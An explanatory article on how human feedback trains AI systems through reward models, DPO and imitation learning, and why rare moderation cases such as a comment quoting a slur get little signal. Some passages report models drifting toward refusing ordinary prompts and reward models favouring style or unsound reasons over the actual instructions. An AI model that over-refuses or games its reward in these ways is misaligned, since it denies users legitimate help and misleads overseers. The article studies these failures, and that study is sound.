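# Training AI on human feedback to match human judgement in uncommon cases

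## Human feedback, human standards and uncommon cases

Training on human feedback teaches an AI system standards that nobody knows how to write down as a program. People judge what the system produces, for example by choosing the better of two answers, scoring a summary out of five, or saying that a comment it removed should have stayed up. Engineers use these judgements to change the system, hoping it will act as those people would have wanted in cases they never looked at. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all trained partly in this way.

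Training on human feedback works best where examples are plentiful, but the cases that worry people are often rare, such as an odd request, a situation that did not exist last year, or a comment that looks like abuse but is really a complaint about abuse. It is an open question how far feedback on ordinary cases helps a model match human judgement in these rare ones, partly because it is hard to say what "human judgement" means there.

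### The working parts

Human feedback is any judgement a person makes about an AI system's output that is used to change the system. It may be a comparison (picking the better of two outputs for the same input), a rating, a written comment, or a correction (replacing the output with the one the system should have given). The reviewer is the person who gives the feedback, and may be a crowd worker, an expert, a moderator or a user.

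The policy is the model that acts or answers. In training it produces far more output than people can read, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an output, and the policy learns from the predicted scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve, which the reward model learns from people, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns by trial and error. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to give verdicts in place of a human reviewer.

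The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Teaching a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward, took about an hour of human time, or 900 bits of feedback according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, and ranked four to nine outputs at a time to supply data for the reward model. Reviewers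 preferred the answers of the trained model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size that had not been trained this way. The procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard stage in building chatbots.

In 2026 human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. In mathematics a program can often check the answer, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers build training pairs without a reviewer by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. AI judges supply verdicts in bulk, sometimes by applying principles that people have written. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, finds that most large training pipelines still rely mainly on two-way choices between outputs. Lambert says the balance between human and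 AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so it is hard to say how many of those choices come from people. Automatic checks work only where a machine can verify correctness, and no program can verify that a comment is hateful. An AI judge can give a verdict on the comment, but someone still has to compare that verdict with what people think.

### A comment that quotes a slur

Suppose a social platform uses a model to find and remove hateful comments. A user writes that a man on the bus called her a slur, and she spells out the slur. Reviewers would keep the comment, but the model removes it. If 1 in every 1,000 comments is of this type, a model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right is still correct 99.9% of the time.

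Philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention. The man used the word, and the woman mentioned it. The example is invented, but the failure is well documented. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote test sentences for hate speech detectors, including 173 that denounce hateful statements by quoting them. Two detectors that they built on BERT, an early language model, classified 26.6% and 32.9% of these correctly, and Perspective, a commercial tool from Google Jigsaw, classified 15.6% correctly. A fourth detector, SiftNinja, scored 79.8%, but this reflects how rarely it flags anything, since it also missed more than 95% of direct threats against protected groups.

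Later models did better but did not eliminate the problem. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested detectors on replies that experts had written to rebut hateful posts. GPT-4 labelled 8.89% of the replies as hateful, and one older detector labelled 24.44%. They also asked the models whether each text, on hate or on misinformation, used or mentioned the harmful language. GPT-4 flagged 15.78% of the harmless replies where it answered that question wrongly, against 4.54% where it answered correctly, which is decent evidence that confusion between use and mention causes many of the removals. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates should not be read as current. The removals also went against what platforms said they wanted. TikTok's rules at the time exempted non-harassing counterspeech, and Facebook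 advised publishers on how to write it to avoid mislabelling.

The case for reward models rests partly on the assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, most people can recognise a backflip, even though few can program one. Leike and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, and a moderator's choice to keep or remove content is such a question. Checking the system's decision takes the same thinking as deciding from scratch, so careful feedback takes about as much work as careful moderation.

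### Rare, new and disputed

The bus comment is rare, but it is not a new kind of comment, because people have always reported insults by repeating them. It also does not seem to be much disputed. When Röttger and colleagues gave each of their 3,901 original test sentences to five trained annotators, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. Agreement on real comments would be somewhat lower, because the researchers wrote the sentences to be clear and left out kinds of speech on which they found no broad consensus. Still, the result shows that people can have little difficulty labelling a type of comment that a detector gets wrong.

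A case can also be new without being rare. Before 2020, no archive of moderated posts contained the claim that a COVID vaccine was a plot to alter people's DNA. Once the vaccines came out, moderators saw the claim constantly, and a reviewer who looked it up would have had little doubt that it was false. Jokes about ethnic groups, by contrast, are old and common, but people disagree about which ones are hateful. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their tests for that reason; one of the campaigners they interviewed said "it's a value judgment thing". Some cases have all three properties. The first time someone asked a chatbot to speak as her dead mother, the request was rare and new, and thoughtful people would have disagreed about it.

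An uncommon case is an input that is rare in the data, new in kind, or both. Whether people disagree about it is a separate question, which affects whether more labels would help. If a case is only rare, developers can look for similar examples and have people label them. If it is new in kind, there are no earlier examples to find, so the system has to extend what it learned from other cases. If people disagree about a case, more labels will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it.

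Rarity is also relative to a particular collection of data. More than 96% of the data used to train InstructGPT was in English, so requests in Swahili were rare in that data even though they are common in Kenya. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT still followed some instructions in other languages. A model is more likely to fail on a type of request when it has seen few examples, but it may succeed by applying what it learned from other types.

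Data collection can make difficult cases even rarer. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, and left those pairs out of the database. Ouyang and colleagues told reviewers to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Both choices are sensible if the aim is clean data, but they mean that the training data may contain no record of the inputs on which reviewers hesitated, in which case the policy cannot learn from that hesitation.

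### Which human judgement

"What people would say" can refer to at least three things, and a system can match one without matching the others. One is a reviewer's first answer. Another is a group's verdict, reached by vote or by a rule the group has adopted. A third is what people would say if they had the relevant facts and time to think. The target judgement is the one the system is meant to reproduce.

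Much of the feedback described so far is close to a first impression, such as a choice between clips made in three to five seconds. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, though the contractors followed detailed written instructions, so their labels also reflected some of the company's considered views. They acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to broader human values.

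In ordinary cases the choice of target seldom matters, because a reviewer's quick judgement, a panel's vote and a considered judgement usually agree. For example, a reviewer would immediately remove a comment saying that all members of some religion should be shot, a panel would vote to remove it, and a week of reflection would change nobody's mind. People have seen such comments many times and the conventions have settled, so the quick answer is in effect one that people already reached through slower thought. The cue that the reviewer reacts to, a threat against a group, is also a reliable sign of what the rule is about. Even on everyday prompts, Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, but many of their choices were between two passable answers, where picking the slightly worse one does little harm.

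Familiar cues are most likely to mislead in uncommon cases. A slur nearly always signals an attack, but in the bus comment it does not. That comment is easy to judge because it includes the words "he called me", and under all three targets it should stay up. But people writing online often leave out quotation marks, as Gligorić and colleagues point out. Suppose the woman had posted only the man's words, including the slur, in reply to a friend who asked how her journey went. A reviewer with a few seconds and no view of the thread would probably remove the comment, but would probably keep it after reading the thread. A panel's decision might depend on who was on it, since some members of the group that the slur targets would prefer not to see the word at all, even in a report. A system that removes the comment has reproduced the reviewer's first-sight judgement, but she would call the removal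 a mistake once she had read the thread.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) provides some data on the difference between quick and slow judgement. The researchers set out to predict the answers people reach by analysis, research and discussion. They collected judgements on estimation problems (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) and on the truth of politicians' statements. People gave better answers in both domains when they had more time to think and look things up, according to FHI, the Oxford institute that published the report. An estimate of the whale's weight can be compared with its actual weight, but no such measure exists for judgements about the slur comment. Extra time will certainly help a reviewer find out what the woman meant, but it is harder to establish whether it also improves his view of how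 much offence a platform should tolerate.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions from their intentions, preferences and values, and points out that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. He adds that an artificial agent needs sound defaults for situations that nobody foresaw, where it has no instruction to follow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly argues that the preferences people reveal by their choices may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to fit their circumstances). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences as something people construct from their values, norms and reasons. On that view, a system should treat a reviewer's click as evidence about what she values, rather than as the goal itself.

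All this favours informed reflection as the target, and for uncommon cases the argument seems right as far as it goes. But nobody can observe what people would say if they knew more and thought longer. A platform can record a first answer within seconds and a vote within days, whereas someone has to predict the reflective answer, and their own opinions can influence the prediction. A developer who overrules reviewers on the grounds that they would change their minds on reflection may be correcting a hasty answer, or may simply disagree with them. Giving reviewers the whole thread and ten minutes per comment gets somewhat closer to informed reflection and leaves the final decision to them, but a platform can do this for very few comments.

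## How comparisons and corrections change a model

Suppose the platform's model is a language model that reads a comment and writes a decision, plus a notice to the user if it removes the comment. The developer has it produce two outputs for the bus comment. Output A keeps the comment, while output B removes it and tells the woman that she broke the rule on hateful language. A reviewer chooses A. The developer uses her choice to adjust the reward model, then uses the reward model to adjust the policy, which decides what happens to real comments.

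### From a click to a score

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that produces a single number. It reads the comment and one output, and returns a score r for that output. To connect scores with clicks, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by paired comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

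P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model predicts that reviewers will choose A 50% of the time if the two outputs have equal scores, and 88% of the time if A's score is 2 points higher.

Training changes the reward model's parameters so that the clicks in the data become more probable. When the reviewer has chosen A, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

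loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

and its gradient, which determines how the parameters move, is

gradient = −σ(r(B) − r(A)) × (∇r(A) − ∇r(B))

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the score of A and lowers the score of B. The factor σ(r(B) − r(A)) scales the size of this change, and it equals the probability that the reward model gave to the option the reviewer rejected.

| Score of chosen output minus score of rejected output | Predicted probability of the reviewer's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
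|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 0.99 |

If the reward model scored removal one point above keeping, the click on the bus comment has a weight of 0.73, about six times that of a pair the model already ranks correctly by 2 points. Training therefore concentrates on whatever the model currently gets wrong. This helps the model learn from an unusual comment, although the total effect also depends on how many such comments the data contains. However, a reviewer's mistake gets just as much weight. After a misclick on a plain death threat, the model's ranking disagrees with the click by 5 points, and the formula cannot distinguish this from an important exception.

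The scores also have no fixed zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every output for one input leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A score of 3 on one comment and 1 on another therefore doesn't mean the system handled the first comment better. A comparison also can't record that both outputs were bad. If both notices to the woman were insulting, the reviewer would still have to pick one, and training would raise its score.

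### From a score to a decision

Developers then train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it had before this stage, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error. The policy writes an output, and the algorithm computes the score minus the penalty and makes outputs with high results more probable.

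The ideal policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy keeps the bus comment 10% of the time, and the reward model now scores keeping it 1 point above removing it. With β = 1, the ideal policy keeps the comment 23% of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 45% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. The reviewer's click and the reward model are the same in all three cases, so the comment's chance of being kept depends heavily on β, which an engineer picked. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, but β has the same kind of influence there.

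Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this formula also works in reverse. If a policy is ideal for some reward, then the reward of an output must equal β log(π(output) / π₀(output)), where π is the policy and π₀ the starting policy, plus a term that is the same for every output to that input. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

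loss = −log σ(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy on the reviewers' pairs as an ordinary classification problem. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. In Rafailov's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the longer procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

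The DPO gradient weights each pair as before, but with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. At the first step the policy equals its starting point, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether or not the model already decides it correctly. After that, the weight depends on how far the policy has moved on the pair, so a pair can keep changing the model even after the model decides it correctly. For example, with β = 0.1, the bus comment pair still has a weight of 0.39 after the policy has gone from keeping the comment 10% of the time to 90%. The weight is still useful, because the language model could degenerate when the researchers left it out.

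Without a reward model, nothing can score outputs that no reviewer has seen. As the policy changes, it writes new outputs that a fixed set of pairs doesn't cover. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with DPO in two ways. When a reward model picked the best and worst of four outputs that the original model had written in advance, the average over six benchmarks rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When it picked from eight outputs that the current policy had just written, the average rose to 62.6. Using the current policy's outputs probably explains most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because the number of outputs also differed.

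### Corrections

When only two decisions are possible, a correction ("keep, don't remove") contains the same information as a comparison ("keep is better than remove"). Corrections contain more information when the output is long. For example, a reviewer who rewrites the notice to the woman gives the model a good notice to learn from, whereas the better of two notices may still be bad.

The simplest way to use a correction is as a new training example. The developer adds the comment and the corrected output to the data, and training reduces −log π(corrected output), which makes that output more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used their contractors' written answers this way. The loss doesn't include the original output, so the model gets no direct signal about what was wrong with that output.

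A developer can also turn the correction into a pair, in which the corrected output is preferred to the original, and use it to train a reward model or to run DPO. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* points out that edits also show which words the reviewer changed, which a ranking alone does not. The pair preserves some of this information. If the reviewer changed only the last sentence of the notice, the identical opening cancels out of the DPO loss, and the training signal starts at the first changed word. A conventional reward model gives each notice one score and has to learn from many pairs which kinds of change raise it.

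Both methods treat cases as if they were independent, but a system's decisions often affect which cases it gets next, so its own errors can produce uncommon cases. Suppose the developer trained the model on the records of human moderators, who always kept comments like the one about the bus, but the model removes that comment by mistake. The woman then posts "You deleted my comment about being called an X", with the slur spelled out. Now the model gets another comment containing a slur, from a user with a recent violation on her record. The moderators' records contain no such comment, because the moderators never made the mistake that provoked it.

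This is a well-known problem in imitation learning, where a system learns a task by copying an expert. One error takes the learned policy into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes further errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its expected cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With a 1% error rate over 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes, rather than the half a mistake one might expect.

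Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy to copy her.
2. Let the current policy act, sometimes with the expert taking a share of the decisions, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole set.
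5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best on a validation test.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes an expert who says whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. She gives these corrections in situations that the learner chose.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A person demonstrated the steering. A policy trained only on these demonstrations did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the policy no longer fell off at all after 15 rounds. Similarly, in Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy trained only on demonstrations never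 learned what to do when Mario was pressed up against one, and he often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those moments and later policies learned to get free.

These demonstrations are convincing, but the conditions were favourable. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could label 5,000 situations per round without using any human time. Even fifteen laps of the racing game needed about 15,000 labels. The theory also requires that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. DAgger's guarantee has the form uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own situations and u is the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u grows with T and the advantage over plain copying can disappear.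 For example, a moderator can restore the woman's comment and apologise, but later corrections will not bring her back if she has already left the platform.

### Feedback from ordinary use

People also give feedback without being asked. They complain to a chatbot that it got a date wrong, or they appeal when a platform removes their comment. Peng and colleagues tested whether such reactions could train a reward model, using WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Satisfied people mostly just ask their next question. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

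The researchers had a language model sort the reactions into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and dropped the neutral ones. They also counted a user's relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive. This left about 186,000 rated answers in four levels. The Bradley-Terry loss requires pairs, which they didn't have, so they trained the reward model to predict the probability that a reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which gives the expected level. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero, a score of 3 here means roughly the same thing for every question. On 948 held-out answers, the model was clearly better than the conventional reward models at separating answers users liked from those they disliked across different questions.

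Its results on standard tests were mixed. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, the larger version scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight conventional models compared. RM-Bench checks whether attractive style misleads a model into choosing a worse answer. On the hard part of that test, the larger version scored 69.7%, and the best conventional model scored 62.8%. Data from more users produced better models than the same amount of data from fewer users. This is encouraging for uncommon cases, since a large user base will run into odd situations that no contractor's prompt contains.

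User reactions can mislead because users have interests of their own. Peng and colleagues found that people often objected when a chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request, so the data recorded good refusals as bad answers. Appeals to a platform would have the same problem. The woman on the bus would appeal, but so would the man who called her a slur, if the platform removed his comments, and people don't write in to say that the platform was right to leave a comment up. Peng and colleagues had a language model find objections to justified refusals and relabel them, which changed about 572 labels. After that, the data reflects the developer's decisions about which complaints count as well as what users thought.

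### Which other comments a correction affects

The reviewer wanted the model to keep the bus comment, and presumably also other comments like it. The gradient contains no such instruction. It changes parameters that the model uses for every comment, so other scores move as well. For a small training step, the change in the score of some other output C is approximately

step size × weight × ∇r(C) · (∇r(A) − ∇r(B))

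The last part measures how much the parameters that would raise C's score overlap with those the click has just changed. If the model represents two comments in similar ways, a correction to one also changes the other's score. Similarity depends on the features the model has already learned, which may not be the ones the reviewer had in mind.

Several different lessons fit the corrected comment equally well. In the table below, X and Y stand for two different slurs.

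| Comment | What reviewers want | If the model learns that complaints about buses are fine | If it learns that reported speech is fine | If it learns that X is fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man on the bus called me an X." | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| "A teacher called my son a Y." | keep | remove | keep | remove |
| "You are an X." | remove | remove | remove | keep |
| "My dad called them all Xs, and he was right." | remove | remove | keep | keep |

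If the model learns only to allow comments about buses, it will remove the next woman's comment because her story takes place in a shop. A model that learns to tolerate X will also let through direct abuse. Learning to allow reported speech is close to what the reviewer meant, but people can exploit that rule by attributing their insults to somebody else. The label is correct in all these cases, but it doesn't show which lesson the model should draw, and adding more labels on near-identical bus comments wouldn't either.

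The 572 relabelled refusals in Peng's data made up only about 0.3% of the training data, but the correction spread widely. Adding them raised the share of test prompts on which the smaller reward model rightly preferred a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, its accuracy on ordinary prompts, where the helpful answer was right, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The average of the two figures rose, so the change was worth making, but a good part of it seems to have been a general shift towards refusing, which a test on only the sensitive prompts would have missed.

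A model can also fail to learn a correction even on the case that the correction was about. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons that formed part of its training data. Training on the dataset raised the model's agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%. On the other 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the output that the human had rejected, and the paper calls this share alignment resistance. The model was wrong both before and after training on 18% of pairs, and it went from right to wrong on 8%. The abstract connects the 26% figure with the parts of the data where a language model also disagreed with the human labels, but the body of the paper calculates it over all the pairs.

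One explanation is that training adds up the updates from all the pairs, and pairs that the model represents similarly can push it in opposite directions. Many of the labels may also be close to arbitrary. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark which outputs were helpful and harmless, and it gave both outputs the same marks on 73% of the pairs. Where the marks differed, they matched the human's preference on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times. So some of the resistance is probably to noisy labels, which is desirable. But the same process would also cancel out a correct label on an unusual comment, because the loss treats a lone exception and a random error the same way. The reward model also had only 435 million parameters, and larger ones may fit their labels better.

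The study also suggests that the reward model had mostly learned what its developers wanted, along with some preferences about tone that no reviewer had asked for. Other things being equal, a harmless output scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. An eloquent output still scored 0.81 points higher than a plain one. When the researchers had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell by 3 percentage points, partly because of changes in how positive the text sounded.

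### Training on reasons

Other forms of feedback fill some of the gaps that comparisons leave. A rating shows how good an output is, not just which of two is better, but *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that reviewers use rating scales inconsistently and tend towards the middle. A correction shows one acceptable output, but not why the original was unacceptable. A written comment can give the reason. For example, "She is reporting abuse, not committing it" rules out the lessons about buses and about X. However, someone has to turn the comment into a number before it can change a model.

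The same survey estimated how much each form of feedback adds, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which reviewers compared outputs and explained their choices. The two-way choices already contained most of the information needed to infer the reviewers' overall preference, and scores and written comments added only a little. But choices are naturally good at predicting choices, and the survey notes that richer feedback matters more for specific aims, such as finding where an argument goes wrong. With the bus comment, for example, the verdict was clear, but the developer still needs to know what to do with the other rows of the table.

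Recent generative reward models write a critique of both outputs before giving a verdict, which makes it possible to train on reasons directly. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct verdicts, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this is a mistake. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a model can be right half the time by guessing, whereas in mathematics it is hard to reach the right answer by bad reasoning because there are so many wrong ones. On HelpSteer3, the researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model.

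Wang and colleagues therefore used the reviewers' written critiques as part of the reward. A wrong verdict earns 0. A correct one earns 1, plus a bonus if the main points of the model's critique sufficiently match those of the human critique, as judged by another language model. After about 70 training steps, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did consistently better with this reward than with one based on verdicts alone.

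The human critiques seem to have been important here. On a hand-checked set of 49 critiques, GPT-5 mini judged 49% correctly when the researchers only asked it whether a critique was sound, and 86% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. The sample is small, but the large difference suggests that the reviewers' reasons contained information the judging model could not supply itself.

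*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines "spurious correctness" as a correct verdict with an unsound reason. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly ranks the sympathetic reply above the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply uses bullet points. A policy trained against such a model may learn to write bullet points. The researchers separately trained the same policy with two reward models that had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.1% and 74.7%. The policy improved with the first, which had 40% spurious correctness, and collapsed with the second, which had 59%.

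They then trained the better of the two further, either on verdicts alone or with a reward that required both a correct verdict and a matching reason. The last column below gives the average score across eight benchmarks for a policy trained with each version. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

| Reward model | Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with an unsound reason | Policy's average score |
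|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reward model slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. This is a measured example of the danger with the bus comment. The labels were right, but the model got better at matching them for reasons nobody intended. The link between the reward model's reasons and the policy's performance is weaker than the paper suggests, because the policy did no worse with the version that had the worst reasons than with the untrained one. The benefit of training on reasons is clearer, and it also appeared with a smaller reward model.

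There are two problems with these percentages. Lai and colleagues compared the models' reasons with reference reasons from Gemini 3 Pro, which either worked backwards from the human verdict or merged several reviewers' comments, so an "unsound" reason is one that differs from Gemini's account. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsound reasons for 12% of its correct verdicts, less than half the rate that Wang and colleagues report for the same model on the same dataset. Separately, a written reason may not be what produced the verdict, in which case training could improve the explanation without changing the underlying habit. The gains in the trained policies suggest that training changes more than the explanations.

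Human critiques are expensive, and most existing datasets have none. Wang and colleagues used a limited set of human critiques to train another model, MetaRM, to predict how well a new critique would match a human one. They then used its predictions where there was no human critique. This worked about as well as having human critiques throughout. The platform could likewise ask reviewers to explain some of their decisions and use a model's predictions for the rest. The bus comment would be a good one for reviewers to explain, because if a model were trained on few explanations of such comments, its predictions of both the reason and the verdict would be guesses.

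## Why uncommon cases receive little signal, and what optimisation does next

Suppose the platform wants to know what its reviewers think about comments that quote a slur to report it. It draws comments at random, sends each to a reviewer, and takes the majority view on those that turn out to be this type. Such comments make up 1 in 1,000. The reviewers are in a hurry, so each label is right only 60% of the time. The platform will accept a 5% chance that the majority is wrong.

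### How many labels a rare type needs

Let n be the number of labels on the type, and assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. The majority can be wrong only if the share of right labels drops from its expected value of 0.6 to 0.5 or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability of a shortfall of size t:

P(shortfall of t or more) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

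Here t is 0.1, so the limit is exp(−0.02n). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(20) / 0.02, or about 150 labels. At a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the platform has to collect about 150,000 random labels to get these 150.

Someone who can recognise the type at a glance still has to scan all 150,000 comments, but only has to label 150 of them. If a glance takes two seconds and a careful label takes a minute, she spends 83 hours scanning and two and a half hours labelling, whereas labelling everything would take 2,500 hours. Nearly all the remaining time goes into the search, which is why methods for finding rare cases matter.

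The result depends heavily on how accurate the labels are.

| Share of labels that are right | Labels needed on the type | Random labels needed at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 17 | 17,000 |
| 70% | 38 | 38,000 |
| 60% | 150 | 150,000 |
| 55% | 600 | 600,000 |

Showing reviewers the whole thread might raise their accuracy from 60% to 90%, which would save more work than any plausible increase in staff. The 60% figure is pessimistic for the bus comment, since two reviewers with that accuracy would agree only 52% of the time. It is more realistic for the version in which the woman posts the man's words without "he called me".

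Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the labels needed. An exact calculation for 60% accuracy gives a little under 70 rather than 150. Other simplifications make the task look too easy. The 5% chance of error applies to a single type, and for a 95% chance of getting all of 100 rare types right, the same inequality gives about 380 labels per type. If reviewers tend to make the same mistake, no number of labels is enough.

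### What a low average hides

Training a reward model reduces its average loss over all the pairs, and that average can be low even if the model gets a rare type of comment completely wrong. For example, suppose a model ranks 999 ordinary pairs correctly by 2 points, for a loss of 0.127 each, and ranks the bus comment wrongly by 5 points, for a loss of 5.01. The average loss is 0.132. If the model also ranked the bus comment correctly by 2 points, the average would be 0.127. Widening the margin on the ordinary pairs from 2 points to 2.04 would lower the average about as much as fixing the bus comment.

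Ordinary pairs also dominate the gradient. The bus comment has a weight of 0.99, about eight times that of an ordinary pair, but the ordinary pairs have a combined weight of 119. Even a small gradient from the bus comment will eventually change how the model judges it if the other pairs don't depend on the same parameters, but pairs that do can cancel that gradient.

Testing can miss the problem too. A random test set of 1,000 comments has a 37% chance of containing no comment of this type, and a set of 10,000 will contain about ten. Testing each type separately, as Röttger and colleagues did for hate speech, can fix this, but only for types that someone has already thought of.

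*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Nvidia's training of small reasoning models. Training on a reward model raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 71.7 to 89.9, and improved nearly all its other results. But its score fell from 66.3 to 45.5 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The researchers attributed this partly to the reward model, which gave higher scores to qualities that people generally like, even where these conflicted with the instruction. Later training, including a stage that used automatic checks, raised the score to 83.7. Even though such instructions are not rare, the fall would have been easy to overlook without a separate test.

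### Learning too much from one comparison

A reward model can also learn too much from the few labels it has on a rare type. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with three answers, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Reviewers compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, so A wins each comparison with probability 0.73.

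Out of 1,000 comparisons, A beats B about 731 times. The loss is lowest when the score gap between them is log(731/269), which is 1.0, the true value. A and C are compared only once, and C has a 27% chance of winning. If C wins, the loss on that pair is −log σ(r(C) − r(A)), which keeps falling as the gap widens. A model that trains for long enough will therefore score C far above A, and the policy will then choose C. Even if A wins, the model will greatly exaggerate the difference. If ten rare answers are each compared with A once, the chance that at least one wins by luck is 96%.

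Random errors do much less damage when labels are plentiful. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a 2026 paper on reward models that learn from graded ratings, reports that replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench test only from 84% to 76%. The model could still learn from thousands of correctly labelled pairs, but a rare type of case has far fewer.

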